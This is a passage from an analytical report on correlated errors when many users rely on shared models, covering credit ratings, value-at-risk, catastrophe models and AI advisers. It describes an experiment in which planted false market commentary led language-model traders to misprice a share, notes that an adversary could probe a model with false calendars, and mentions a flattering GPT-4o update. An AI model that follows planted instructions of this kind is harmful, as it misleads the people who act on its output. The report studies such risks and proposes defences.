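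CDO managers also displaced investors who might have disagreed with the ratings. The traditional buyers of lower-rated mortgage tranches had studied the underlying loans carefully. CDO managers, whose income depended on volume, paid more, and by the middle of the decade they were buying virtually all the BBB tranches, so the prices no longer reflected the opinion of anyone who had looked at the mortgages. Reliance on a shared source can therefore weaken a panel by driving out independent judges as well as by influencing them.

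### Whether one formula caused the failure

The best-known account of the crisis blames the Gaussian copula. Wired's *The formula that killed Wall Street* describes how the mathematician David Li introduced the method to credit markets and "everybody from bond investors and Wall Street banks to ratings agencies and regulators" adopted it. On this account, the crisis happened because so many people trusted the same flawed model.

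MacKenzie and Spears's interviews contradict the part about trust. Before the crisis, five mathematical modellers at banks and hedge funds gave the researchers an opinion of the Gaussian copula. Four disliked it, including two who had made important contributions to it. They knew, for example, that it could match market prices only if they entered different correlations for different tranches of the same pool. The model treats correlation as a property of the pool, so one figure should have worked for every tranche.

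Traders kept using the formula partly because it helped them communicate. Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) are hard to compare, so traders ran the formula backwards to find the correlation that a given price implied, and used that correlation to discuss deals. This worked only if both sides had similar models.

Pay gave traders a stronger reason to use the same model as other banks. They wanted to count ten years of expected profit from a deal towards that year's bonus, and accountants were more likely to allow this if the valuation came from the standard model. A trader with a better model could lose money for years, because prices would continue to follow the standard one. J.P. Morgan, which had developed the standard model, adopted it internally only a year later, because everyone else had.

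Advisers may therefore keep relying on a shared tool even after they are told about its defects. An analyst who suspects that an AI model is wrong about troop movements may still find it easier to defend a report that agrees with the answer everyone else got from the model.

The formula was also less central to the crisis than *Wired* suggests. The banks' derivatives departments, which used the most developed versions of it, lost large but survivable sums. The ruinous losses came from mortgage CDOs, which the agencies mostly rated with simpler models of the same family. MacKenzie and Spears put more weight on the default data from good times and on how the agencies divided the work. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie 2011) explains that one group in an agency rated mortgage securities and a separate group rated CDOs. The CDO group started from the first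 group's ratings, so an error in them passed into the CDO's rating.

A telephone call in March 2007 supports the view that the inputs mattered more than the formula. Staff from the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch what would happen to its ratings if house prices fell by 1 or 2 per cent for an extended period. Fitch replied that its models would break down completely, and that a 2 per cent decline might harm tranches as high as AA or AAA. Fitch recognised the danger when asked, but it had based its ratings on the assumption that prices would keep rising.

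Goldman Sachs may have benefited from using different inputs. It estimated defaults and correlations from market prices instead of historical records, and MacKenzie and Spears suggest this helped it decide to get out of subprime mortgages in late 2006. They call this a hypothesis because lawsuits against the bank prevented them from interviewing the people involved.

### Payment, shopping and discretion

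Much of the failure can be explained without a shared model. The issuer of a security pays for its rating, so an agency that is too strict may lose the business. Senator Carl Levin told a hearing of the Senate's investigations subcommittee that the three agencies' combined annual revenue had risen from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex products. Coval and colleagues quote an internal message from April 2007 in which an analyst complained that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk and wrote that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

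Issuers paid the agencies to rate their securities, which created a conflict of interest. In 2005 a committee of central bankers judged this conflict no worse for structured products than for ordinary bonds, and expected the agencies' concern for their reputations to restrain them. But Richard Michalek, a former Moody's employee, later told the Commission in *Statement of Richard Michalek* that the failures were "neither surprising nor unexpected" given the incentives.

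Agencies also departed from their own models. John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its main model supported. The CDOs with the largest adjustments were later downgraded the most. Human judgement made the ratings worse instead of correcting the model's errors. A decision-maker therefore cannot assume that analysts who depart from an AI model's answer have good reasons.

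Issuers could also shop for ratings by approaching several agencies and hiring the most generous. Shopping works best when the agencies are independent. Suppose three agencies each overrate a weak security 20 per cent of the time. If they err independently, an issuer that needs one generous rating can find it 49 per cent of the time. If the agencies always agree, it succeeds only 20 per cent of the time. An issuer that needs two generous ratings will find them among three independent agencies only 10 per cent of the time.

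Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found some evidence that issuers shopped for favourable ratings, because tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded later. But more than 80 per cent of the tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, which should have made shopping much harder. So many of these tranches failed that the agencies must have had something in common, which could have been the formula, the house-price data or payment by issuers. Benmelech and Dlugosz give anecdotal evidence that one main cause was heavy reliance on statistical models that did not account for how a downturn makes defaults rise together.

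The monoculture explanation is therefore partly right. Shared data and assumptions about house prices probably did more than the Gaussian copula to make the agencies' ratings alike, and shared incentives discouraged the agencies from looking for the error. No one has separated these causes well enough to say how much of the failure would have remained if each agency had built its own model.

### How AI advice compares

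The agencies let outsiders download their rating software, which helped issuers exploit it. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding, and so probably riskiest, securities that would still produce large AAA tranches. The developers of leading AI models publish much less about how their systems work. This secrecy gives the minister little protection, because a hostile state that can buy access to a model can try out false calendars until one misleads it, without knowing how the model works. Random variation and frequent updates make such testing less reliable, but secrecy also makes honest scrutiny harder. First Pacific Advisors could ask Fitch which assumptions drove its ratings, but nobody at an AI developer could give an equally clear answer about a model's advice on troop movements, so overall AI advice is worse placed than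 credit ratings were.

Issuers paid the agencies that rated their securities, whereas an AI developer normally earns its money from the adviser who asks the question. A state whose army is being assessed, for example, doesn't pay for the model's opinion. AI advice is therefore less exposed to this conflict of interest, though a developer still has a reason to please its users, as the flattering update to GPT-4o showed. Analysts can also do what issuers did when they shopped for ratings, by rephrasing a question until they get the answer they want. Unlike an issuer, an analyst can do this with almost no effort and without anyone else knowing.

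Reliance on credit ratings was written into rules. International banking rules required only half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones, and many investment managers could buy little or nothing below investment grade. Even an investor who doubted a rating therefore had to act on it. Advisers generally consult AI models by choice, so they can stop more easily than those investors could. This advantage lasts as long as no regulator or ministry makes approval depend on a particular model's assessment.

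**Speed of correction.** According to Weill (2010), *Testimony of Nicolas Weill*, Moody's still believed in early 2007 that the mortgage securities it rated had enough protection. The mass downgrades that began that July shocked the markets and set off sales of the downgraded securities. An AI developer can repair or withdraw a faulty model everywhere within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so AI advice can be corrected faster once someone has found the fault. But finding it may take longer. Missed mortgage payments eventually exposed the bad ratings, while many of the questions that advisers answer have no such test. If the minister wrongly called up her reserves and no attack followed, she could not tell whether her advisers had been mistaken or the reserves had deterred the enemy.

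## Shared risk models in finance and insurance

Credit ratings harmed investors because the agencies were wrong about the loans. Some shared models in finance can do harm even when they are right, because many firms act on them at once and move the market. Insurance is closer to the minister's situation, because insurers buy estimates of hurricane and earthquake losses from a few suppliers, and acting on those estimates doesn't change how likely a hurricane or earthquake is.

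### Value-at-risk

Value-at-risk is a standard measure of how much a firm could lose. It is the loss that the firm should exceed only with a small, stated probability over a stated period. For a loss X and a probability α, it is the smallest amount x for which:

P(X > x) ≤ α

A fund with a one-day value-at-risk of $2.33 million at α = 0.01 should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. The measure doesn't show how much more. If two funds report the same figure, one might lose $3 million on such a day and the other $50 million.

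In the simplest case, daily returns average zero and follow a normal distribution, and value-at-risk at the 1 per cent level is 2.33 times the value of the holding times its volatility (the standard deviation of its daily returns). A $100 million holding with a volatility of 1 per cent has a value-at-risk of $2.33 million. Firms and their lenders often cap value-at-risk, so a fund at its cap must hold less when volatility rises.

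### How a common limit can amplify a shock

Suppose many similar funds each hold $100 million of the same shares and have a ceiling of $2.33 million. The loop then runs as follows.

1. Bad news raises the shares' volatility from 1 to 1.25 per cent. Each fund's value-at-risk rises to $2.91 million, which breaks the ceiling.
2. Each fund sells $20 million of shares to get back under it.
3. The funds all sell at once, with few buyers, and prices swing more widely.
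4. The wider swings raise measured volatility, so the funds break the ceiling again and have to sell more.

The table assumes that volatility rises by 0.15 percentage points for every $10 million that each fund sells. It leaves out the fall in share prices, which would cause losses and might force further sales.

| Stage | Daily volatility | Most that each fund may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 1.00% | $100 million |
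| After the news | 1.25% | $80 million |
| After the first sales | 1.55% | $65 million |
| After the second sales | 1.78% | $56 million |
| After the third sales | 1.91% | $52 million |
| Where the loop settles | 2.00% | $50 million |

If only one fund had followed the rule, its sales would hardly have affected the market and it could have stopped at $80 million. Because all the funds did, each had to sell half its shares. In a market with more buyers, where the same sales raised volatility only a third as much, the funds would have stopped at $72 million.

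Every fund in this example received a correct answer. Volatility had risen at every stage, and each fund was safer for having sold. If a fund had consulted ten more risk models, all accurate and built separately, they would all have produced the same signal to sell. The minister seeks several advisers so that one can catch another's mistake, but that does not help here because the models made no mistake. The funds lacked information about how many others were about to sell.

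The minister's reports do not normally change what the neighbouring army does. They could do so if both governments consulted the same model and it advised both to mobilise, since each mobilisation would make the other look more necessary.

### The quantitative funds' losses in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several of the most consistently profitable US hedge funds lost large sums within three days, while most of the market was calm. They were quantitative funds, which choose shares by statistical rules. Many were also market-neutral, meaning they bought some shares and bet against others of equal total value so that the effects of a general rise or fall in the market would cancel out. According to press reports the following week, the funds had lost between 5 and 30 per cent so far that month. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation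 moves, several days in a row".

Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had no access to the funds' records, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) they simulated a simple market-neutral strategy. Each day, the strategy bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and bet against the best-performing ones. Khandani and Lo calculated its returns without extra borrowing and with the heavier borrowing they thought realistic for such funds.

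| Date | Return without extra borrowing | Return with heavy borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

In 2006 the strategy's daily returns without extra borrowing had a standard deviation of only 0.52 per cent, so all four days were extreme. The rebound suggests that nothing had permanently gone wrong with the shares. Khandani and Lo's "unwind hypothesis" is that at least one large fund had to close its positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments, by selling the shares it owned and buying back the ones it had bet against. Funds with similar portfolios then lost money on both sides, and many cut their positions before Thursday's opening, by choice or because they had reached limits set by their lenders. Khandani and Lo call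 this "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous", because so many funds did it at the same time.

In the simulation with heavy borrowing, a fund that kept all its positions would have finished Friday about 7 per cent below its Monday evening value. A fund that halved its positions on Thursday evening would have finished about 16 per cent down, because it missed half of the rebound. But its manager could not have known then that a rebound was coming, and a manager who held on through a fourth day of losses might have lost the fund.

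The funds had similar portfolios partly because they had studied the same price histories with similar methods and found the same patterns. Khandani and Lo add that many of them used standard risk models from a few suppliers, such as MSCI Barra and Northfield, which almost certainly exposed them to some of the same risks. The use of shared risk models is the closest parallel in this episode to several advisers relying on one AI model.

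They also use a thought experiment to show that the quality of the shared method matters little. In it, a popular strategy buys every share with an odd identification number and bets against every share with an even one. The rule is silly, but if one large fund abandons it in a hurry, every other fund that uses it will lose money. The same would happen with an excellent rule if enough funds used it.

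Value-at-risk fails in these conditions because firms estimate it from past price movements and assume that their own trades do not affect prices. If a strategy is so popular that selling it moves the market, its users are a source of risk, and price data from before it became popular will not reflect that risk. The average daily return of Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy fell from 1.38 per cent in 1995 to 0.13 per cent in 2007, which they attribute partly to growing competition. Funds borrowed more to keep up their returns, so they had less room for losses when the selling began. The same strategy had shown no sign of stress in August 1998, when Russia's debt default ruined the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management.

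Khandani and Lo describe their account as tentative and based on indirect evidence. Their follow-up, which has the same main title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), uses transaction data. It concludes that funds had been reducing their positions throughout July and that traders who normally stood ready to buy and sell began withdrawing their money on 8 August. It dates the main sell-off to the morning of 6 August, a day before the simulated losses became severe. Neither paper establishes how many funds were following a value-at-risk limit, so August 2007 is good evidence for the loop in general but weaker evidence for that rule.

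The episode also suggests that human approval may not be enough to make shared AI advice safe. In 2007, fund managers and lenders had days to decide whether to cut positions. The selling loop still happened because selling was sensible for each of them.

### Why insurers share catastrophe models

An insurer that covers houses in Florida needs to know how much a severe hurricane would cost it, but severe hurricanes are too rare for it to work this out from its own claims records. It therefore uses a catastrophe model, which simulates thousands of possible storms and the damage each would do. Most insurers get their models from a specialist supplier. The insurer still decides which policies to sell and at what price, just as an analyst who consults an AI assistant still writes her own report.

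Insurers were making the same mistakes as one another long before they had computers. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) describes a case from 1693, when a French fleet attacked a convoy of about 400 English and Dutch merchant ships. Much of the industry had insured the convoy and underestimated the danger of putting so many valuable ships in one place. The losses came to around £1 million, and 33 underwriters went bankrupt.

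Three suppliers, RMS, AIR and EQECAT, dominated catastrophe modelling in the 2010s. Heinrich and colleagues reproduce survey results from Bermuda's financial regulator showing that insurers and reinsurers came to depend on fewer models.

| Models used | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| RMS only | 33% | 41% |
| AIR only | 6% | 19% |
| RMS and AIR | 36% | 41% |
| EQECAT and RMS | 3% | 0% |
| All three | 21% | 0% |

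By 2017 no firm reported using the third supplier, and 59 per cent of firms relied on a single model. Two firms picked at random that year had about an 85 per cent chance of sharing at least one supplier. These figures are old and cover only Bermuda, a major centre for reinsurance (insurance for insurers).

Regulation probably contributed to insurers' use of shared risk models. The European Union's Solvency II rules, in force since 2016, require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, which is value-at-risk with α = 0.005. Insurers must also use certified models. Heinrich and colleagues argue that these requirements were so strict that they pushed firms to buy models from outside. A rule that improves each firm's model can therefore reduce the number of different models used across the industry.

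The insurer Amlin and the University of Oxford began a research project on this problem in the early 2010s. In November 2015 it produced a white paper, the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party's *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*. According to the launch announcement, Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015), the paper had 30 contributors, including academics, insurers, brokers, a Bank of England actuary and employees of RMS and AIR, the two suppliers that Bermuda's firms relied on most.

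The Working Party defines systemic risk as risk that comes from how the parts of a system interact, even if each part works well alone. It divides the causes into three groups:

- **Modelling.** The data, the model itself or the process of running it may be faulty.
- **Organisation.** Regulation, competition and the market for models may lead firms to the same choices.
- **Behaviour.** Users may trust a model without thinking, which the white paper calls "autopilot", or read its results through their own biases.

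It argues that how people use a model can matter far more than its mathematics. It also proposes a scorecard that a firm or regulator could use to judge whether its habits were adding to the shared risk. The Working Party intended this as a rough indication, not an exact measurement. The minister's agencies could use something similar, because they too can observe their own habits more easily than they can measure how correlated their errors are.

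### What happened when simulated insurers used more models

Amlin, by then called MS Amlin, also paid for the simulation by Heinrich and colleagues, which tested how the number of risk models in use affects the number of insurers that fail together. The simulated insurance industry had 20,000 properties in four regions, and a catastrophe struck each region about once every 33 years on average. Insurers sold policies, bought reinsurance and paid dividends. They went bankrupt if they could not pay claims, and new firms entered the market.

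Every insurer relied on one of up to four risk models. Each model underestimated the risk in a different one of four regions and overestimated it in the other three, so the models were equally accurate overall. In the first setting all firms used the same model, and in the others they were divided among two, three or four. The researchers ran each setting 400 times over 4,000 simulated months and excluded the first 1,200 months from their averages so that the starting conditions would not affect the results. The same catastrophes happened at the same times in every setting.

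The table shows the number of bankruptcy waves in which more than a tenth of all firms failed. Firms held twice the capital their models required in the first two columns of results, and only the required amount in the last column.

| Models in use | With reinsurance | Without reinsurance | With reinsurance, half the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4,212 | 4,385 | 22,486 |
| Two | 3,013 | 2,453 | 16,137 |
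| Three | 1,981 | 1,686 | 12,419 |
| Four | 1,561 | 1,229 | 10,323 |

With reinsurance and the larger capital reserve, using four models instead of one cut these large waves by 63 per cent, but the total number of bankruptcy waves hardly changed. The theory of correlated errors predicts this. Firms' models were equally good in every setting, so firms were misled about as often with four models as with one. But with four, a catastrophe in any one region surprised only about a quarter of them.

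Customers also fared better when insurers used a wider range of risk models. The average number of insurers rose from 52 with one model to about 68 with more models, and about 50 per cent more properties went uninsured when firms used one model than when they used four.

Reinsurance spreads a large loss over more firms, but it can also leave one firm with unpaid claims when another goes bankrupt. Large waves of bankruptcies were 17 to 27 per cent more common with reinsurance than without it when firms used two or more models, but slightly less common when they all used the same one.

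Capital mattered even more than variety of models. Firms that shared one model but held the larger reserve had fewer than half as many large waves as firms that used four models and held the smaller reserve. For the minister, the equivalent of capital is anything that limits the damage when all her advisers are wrong, such as a small force that stays on alert regardless of the reports.

INET Oxford's summary of the study, *Preventing insurance industry bankruptcy cascade requires more diverse risk models*, overstates the result by presenting it as confirmation of the industry's fears. Heinrich and colleagues call their simulated world "entirely hypothetical" and did not fit it to data from a real market. They also designed the risk models to have separate blind spots. Real suppliers use many of the same storm records and much of the same science, so their models may underestimate risk in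 the same region. Using a variety of models would then help less, just as switching between AI models helps less when their errors overlap. The simulation shows how much an industry could gain from models that err in different places, but not whether such models exist.

### AI traders and false market commentary

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, including Andrew Lo, 2026) is the most direct experimental study of AI in markets so far. It reports three experiments with language models as traders.

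The first measured how alike the models' decisions were. Seven models each saw 64 invented market situations, which varied in the gap between the share's price and its fair value, past price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model responded five times to every situation, and the researchers averaged its responses. They then removed the part of each model's trading that the gap between price and fair value could explain, and correlated the remainder for each of the 21 pairs of models.

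The remaining behaviour was more strongly correlated between more capable models, as measured by general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Capability accounted for about half of the variation between pairs. Sharing a developer made no significant difference, which agrees with much of the evidence from benchmarks. The variance of this remaining behaviour was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. Under the formula for the effective number of advisers, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about two independent ones.

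That figure doesn't measure shared error, though, because the leftover behaviour includes sensible reactions to price trends or analysts' views, on which good traders might well agree. The 21 pairs also come from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs, so they provide weaker statistical evidence than 21 independent observations would.

In the second experiment, Ross and colleagues placed AI traders in a simulated market for one share. Its fair value started at $100, jumped to $120 a third of the way through and fell to $90 after two thirds. The AI traders received an imprecise estimate of this value, while "noise traders" bought and sold at random. The average gap between the price and the fair value shrank as AI traders replaced noise traders. When all the traders used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the gap averaged about $1.33. It was $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with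 Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agreement among the AI traders helped here because their shared view was roughly right.

In the third experiment, each AI trader saw eight comments every round, all claiming that the estimate of fair value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and telling traders to use a lower figure. When the fair value was $120, a trader who believed the comments would have valued the share at $92 to $96, and would have sold at $100 instead of buying.

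The AI traders mostly did as the comments instructed. With no random traders left, the average gap between price and fair value was five to seven times what it was when all trading was random. With harmless commentary, all AI orders moved the price towards fair value. With these comments, the share fell to 68 per cent for Gemini, 54 per cent for Haiku and 42 per cent for Sonnet. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst, which fits the paper's title, but three models and three runs per condition are too few to establish a pattern.

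Even so, the experiment shows that the same AI traders can correct prices or distort them, depending on whether their shared information is true. It is weaker evidence about the effects of sharing a model. Every AI trader read the same false comments, so traders built on different models could have failed together too. Each simulated market contained only one kind of model besides the random traders, so the experiment did not test whether a mixture of models would have distorted prices less. It also compared AI traders with random ones rather than with people, who might have believed the comments as well.

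For the minister, the nearest equivalent is a false calendar of exercises that all five agencies' assistants retrieve.

### Why other experiments find less herding

A 2025 study by Hansen and Lee at the US Federal Reserve was more reassuring. They ran language models through laboratory tests of herding, in which each trader receives a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. The AI agents relied more on their own hints than people do and were less inclined to follow earlier traders.

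These findings need not contradict those of Ross and colleagues. Both experiments could be measuring the same disposition, a tendency to give more weight to the information one receives than to what other traders do. A trader with this tendency will avoid herding when everyone has a different private hint, but she will make the same mistake as everyone else when they all see the same false comments.

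Herding is also only one cause of shared mistakes. It requires people to see and copy each other, but the minister's five agencies could make the same mistake without any contact if one model gave them all the same answer. A test of whether AI agents copy one another would not detect this. However, the herding experiments suggest that if each agency gives its assistant its own secret intelligence, the assistants may make good use of it.

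Two other experiments suggest that AI traders are less predictable than either result implies. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that language-model traders, like human ones, expected recent price trends to continue and showed the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. The traders still disagreed with one another, and they traded more when they disagreed more. Changing their instructions changed these habits. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), the behavior of markets with language-model agents varied so widely that it was hard to predict whether a price bubble would form.

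Whether AI traders behave alike depends a good deal on what the researchers held constant. AI traders look most alike when they share a prompt, a task and a stream of news, as in the experiment with false comments, and more varied when they have private information or different instructions. Real advisers fall in between because they have their own files but read the same newspapers. However, none of these experiments has put human advisers between the models and the decision.

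### Common outages and common misjudgements

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) treat the widespread use of one model as a threat to financial stability. Both work in the Federal Reserve System but do not write on its behalf. Their reasoning about AI agents also applies to a panel of advisers, because a fault in a shared model affects every user at once and adding more agents does not dilute it.

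The paper goes further and claims that monitoring cannot remove the danger of irreversible harm, so only limiting dependence beforehand will work. This conclusion follows partly from the paper's assumptions, including that a reviewer cannot step in before an irreversible action. That assumption may fit AI agents that trade by themselves within milliseconds, but it fits the minister's panel much less well, because people read the reports before she decides whether to call up the reserves. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers are illustrations rather than estimates from real markets.

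One of their results could apply to human advisers. If AI agents defer to one another more under stress, their errors become correlated even when no outside event has affected them all. Analysts who are unsure on the night of a crisis may likewise give more weight to other agencies' conclusions. The minister could then lose independent advice when it is most needed, even from agencies that use different models.

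European regulators have received a similar warning. Ross and colleagues cite a December 2025 report for the concern that firms which adopt similar AI models may come to behave more alike, become harder to supervise and rely more on unreliable output. Stephen Cecchetti and others wrote the report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system.

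These are warnings about what could happen, but the harm so far has come mostly from older technology. August 2007 is one case. Ross and colleagues cite another, the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading briefly wiped almost $1 trillion off share prices. For language models, the main evidence from a real market is the study of ChatGPT outages mentioned earlier, which found signs of shared error among small investors. No one has yet traced a financial crisis to several firms' reliance on one language model.

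Discussions of dependence on a few AI suppliers often combine the danger of an outage, in which the service stops for everyone, with the danger of a misjudgement, in which it keeps running and gives everyone the same bad answer. Nagaraj and Lee model an accidental fault of either kind as a single shock to all users, which makes sense for AI agents that act alone. But the two faults affect human advisers very differently. An assistant that is unavailable 0.1 per cent of the time is down for about nine hours a year, and everyone who needs it during those hours knows. The advisers work more slowly without it, but their judgements become more independent. If the assistant is instead misleading on 0.1 per cent of questions, the advisers' reports still arrive on time, and nobody knows which ones are unreliable.

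Common outages and common misjudgements can also have different causes. Two unrelated models can go down together because they run in the same data centre, even if they don't make the same mistakes. Running models on separate continents doesn't prevent them from both misinterpreting the same troop movements. The number of suppliers firms use is therefore a better guide to the risk of a common outage than to the risk of a common misjudgement.

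Nagaraj and Lee point out that a widely shared model is an attractive target, because an attacker gains more as the number of users grows, while the attack may take no more effort. A hostile state could try to take the assistants offline if it wanted to delay the minister's decision, but it would do better to keep the assistants running if it wanted her to leave the reserves at home.

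## Ways to restore independence among advisers

The minister cannot repair a faulty model herself, but she can ask her agencies to change when they consult it, what they tell her about it and which models they use. Financial regulators have begun to supervise some shared suppliers, though mainly to keep their services running.

### Judging before consulting the model

The simplest remedy is for each analyst to write down an answer before asking the model. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure based on this idea, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree:

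1. A person and an AI judge the same case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without AI advice, and the side that person takes wins.

The researchers compared this with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. The tree was more accurate in all ten of the datasets described earlier, which cover more than 41,000 decisions. Its advantage ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and was 4.45 points overall (95 per cent interval 3.73 to 5.27).

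The gain came entirely from the 77 per cent of cases that the AI judged correctly. In those cases, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than ordinary AI advice. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than ordinary AI advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people working alone.

To see why, suppose a person has probability p of judging correctly on a question the AI gets wrong. The tree reaches the right answer only if both people judge correctly, because the first must disagree with the AI and the second must side with the first. If they err independently, the probability of this is p². With ordinary advice, a person who was right at first only has to keep her answer, which people did 80 per cent of the time, so the probability is 0.8p. The tree therefore does worse whenever p is below 0.8.

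Questions that mislead an AI are often hard for people too. Tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47 per cent of the time, but they sided with its right answers 71 per cent of the time, about twice as often as people with ordinary advice accepted a correction. Stubbornness makes people waste good advice but also protects them from bad advice, and the tree replaces that stubbornness with a tie-breaker's fresh opinion.

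The table shows how this could affect the minister on questions where the shared model is wrong. It assumes that each analyst working alone would be right on 60 per cent of those questions, that people err independently, and that she follows the majority of five agencies.

| How each agency reaches its answer | Each agency right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 60% | 32% |
| With ordinary AI advice | 48% | 54% |
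| With a confirmation tree | 36% | 75% |

The tree does badly here because the model's answer counts as a vote inside every agency. The minister could keep the separate judgements but count the model only once, by collecting each analyst's first answer and adding the model's answer as a sixth vote. On these questions, the six votes would favour the wrong answer 32 per cent of the time and tie 35 per cent of the time. After a tie, she would at least know to look for more evidence.

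She should also ask each analyst for a second answer after they consult the model. If the analysts split three to two before consulting it and then all call the movements an exercise, she can see that the model may have produced the agreement.

The tree is still a good choice for someone who wants the highest average accuracy. If the gains and losses stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, it would beat ordinary advice as long as the AI was right more than about 53 per cent of the time. But it is a poor defence against the occasional question on which the model misleads everyone.

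Asking the AI to explain its advice may not work as well as using the tree. Berger and colleagues compared the tree with 16 versions of AI advice that included explanations or other aids, and the tree was more accurate than 11 of them. It was less accurate than three, all of which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task in which people alone were right only 51 per cent of the time.

The researchers calculated the tree's results by pairing judgements that people had already made, so nobody has shown that it works as well in a live organisation. Some of the AIs were also much simpler than a language model. The one that judged hotel reviews, for example, relied on word counts.

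The tree requires a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. Recording a first answer takes only the analyst's time, but it is easy to undermine. An analyst who asks an AI assistant to summarise the intercepts before writing down her own view has already consulted the model. Someone in a hurry may also write a careless first answer, knowing she can change it later.

### Choosing models that make different mistakes

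Agencies could also use different models. Switching to another developer's model may help little, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes. The benefit also depends on how the agencies divide the models among themselves.

Suppose five agencies each repeat their model's answer, and the models err independently on 10 per cent of questions. If three agencies use one model and two use another, the majority always follows the first model and is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If two agencies use one model, two use a second and one uses a third, the majority is wrong only when at least two models err, which happens 2.8 per cent of the time. Either arrangement helps a minister who acts on a single warning, because all five agencies are wrong together only 1 per cent of the time with two models and 0.1 per cent with three. Real models' errors overlap, so the gains would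 be smaller.

The agencies can measure that overlap by collecting past questions with known answers, putting each question to every candidate model several times, and counting how often the models in each combination were wrong together. They would then choose the combination with the fewest joint failures, even if it included two models from one developer or a slightly weaker model that made unusual mistakes.

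If two models each err on 10 per cent of 200 such questions, they would share about two errors if their errors were independent and 20 if they overlapped completely, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. But a trigger that affects 1 per cent of questions has a 13 per cent chance of not appearing in the sample. An agency may also struggle to find 200 old questions that have known answers and resemble the one it now faces.

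*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, by Ross Tieman and Evan Markou of the Australian National University, offers a way to compare models without knowing any right answers. It uses a compression program, which shortens a file by exploiting repeated patterns. If two models write in similar patterns, their responses will compress better together than separately. For responses x and y, the distance between them is:

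distance = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Here C is the compressed length, and xy is the two responses joined together. The distance is near 0 if the second response adds almost nothing new and near 1 if the two share almost no patterns.

A compression program can also measure two responses as similar just because they use the same characters equally often. The researchers therefore shuffled the contents of each response, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that the shuffled versions could explain. The remaining distance reflected the order in which the models arranged the contents.

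Researchers collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They compared the distance between each pair of models with the wrong answers the pair shared on ten benchmarks. More distant pairs shared fewer mistakes on all ten, after the researchers adjusted for the models' ability and how similar their responses were in meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95 per cent interval −0.309 to −0.122), but the correlation was clearly different from zero on only four benchmarks.

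The most distant pairs had 48 per cent less shared failure beyond chance than the closest pairs, but they still failed together more often than chance would predict. When the pairs were grouped by how much their responses differed in meaning, shared failure barely varied between groups. A minister therefore cannot tell whether two assistants have separate blind spots by checking whether they usually express different ideas. Compression distance without the correction for shuffled text would be no better, because pairs that were more distant by that measure shared slightly more mistakes.

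A correlation of −0.216 is weak, so the measure is better for drawing up a shortlist than for making the final choice. The researchers tested pairs of models and left open whether choosing distant ones would improve a whole panel. They measured errors on ordinary benchmarks, and two models that write differently could still mislead advisers in the same crisis.

However the agencies select models, they would have to repeat the tests whenever a model changed. They may also have to accept a less accurate model for the sake of variety. And if every assistant retrieves the same false calendar, using different models may not help.

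### Recording where the advice came from

The minister would be less likely to overrate the advisers' agreement if each report listed the AI model its author had used. Shelby recommends that firms keep a register of every AI system that an important service depends on. He warns that such registers are often incomplete, because AI comes built into a purchased product or a team adds it without telling anyone.

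The minister needs a record for each report, because a register of suppliers would not be detailed enough. Each record should include the model and version, the date of the consultation, the question, the documents the assistant retrieved, its answer, and the analyst's first judgement.

With these records, the minister can count independent sources instead of agencies. In the earlier example, five independent reports of an exercise brought the odds to 59,049 to 1. If the records show that three agencies repeated one model's answer and the other two worked separately, she has three sources, and the odds are 729 to 1. If all five conclusions rested on the same published calendar, the odds could be as low as 9 to 1.

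Counting a model only once is deliberately cautious. The three analysts who used it may have checked its answer against their own intercepts, which would make their reports worth more than one source. The records would also help the minister see whether they did.

One office has to compare the five records, because no agency can see what the others used. That office should put the number of separate sources on the first page of its summary. Even a diagram of the sources did not eliminate correlation neglect in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, so a list of models in an appendix would probably do little to reduce it.

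Records also help after a failure. If a developer announces a fault in one version of its model, the agencies can use the records to find every report that relied on that version.

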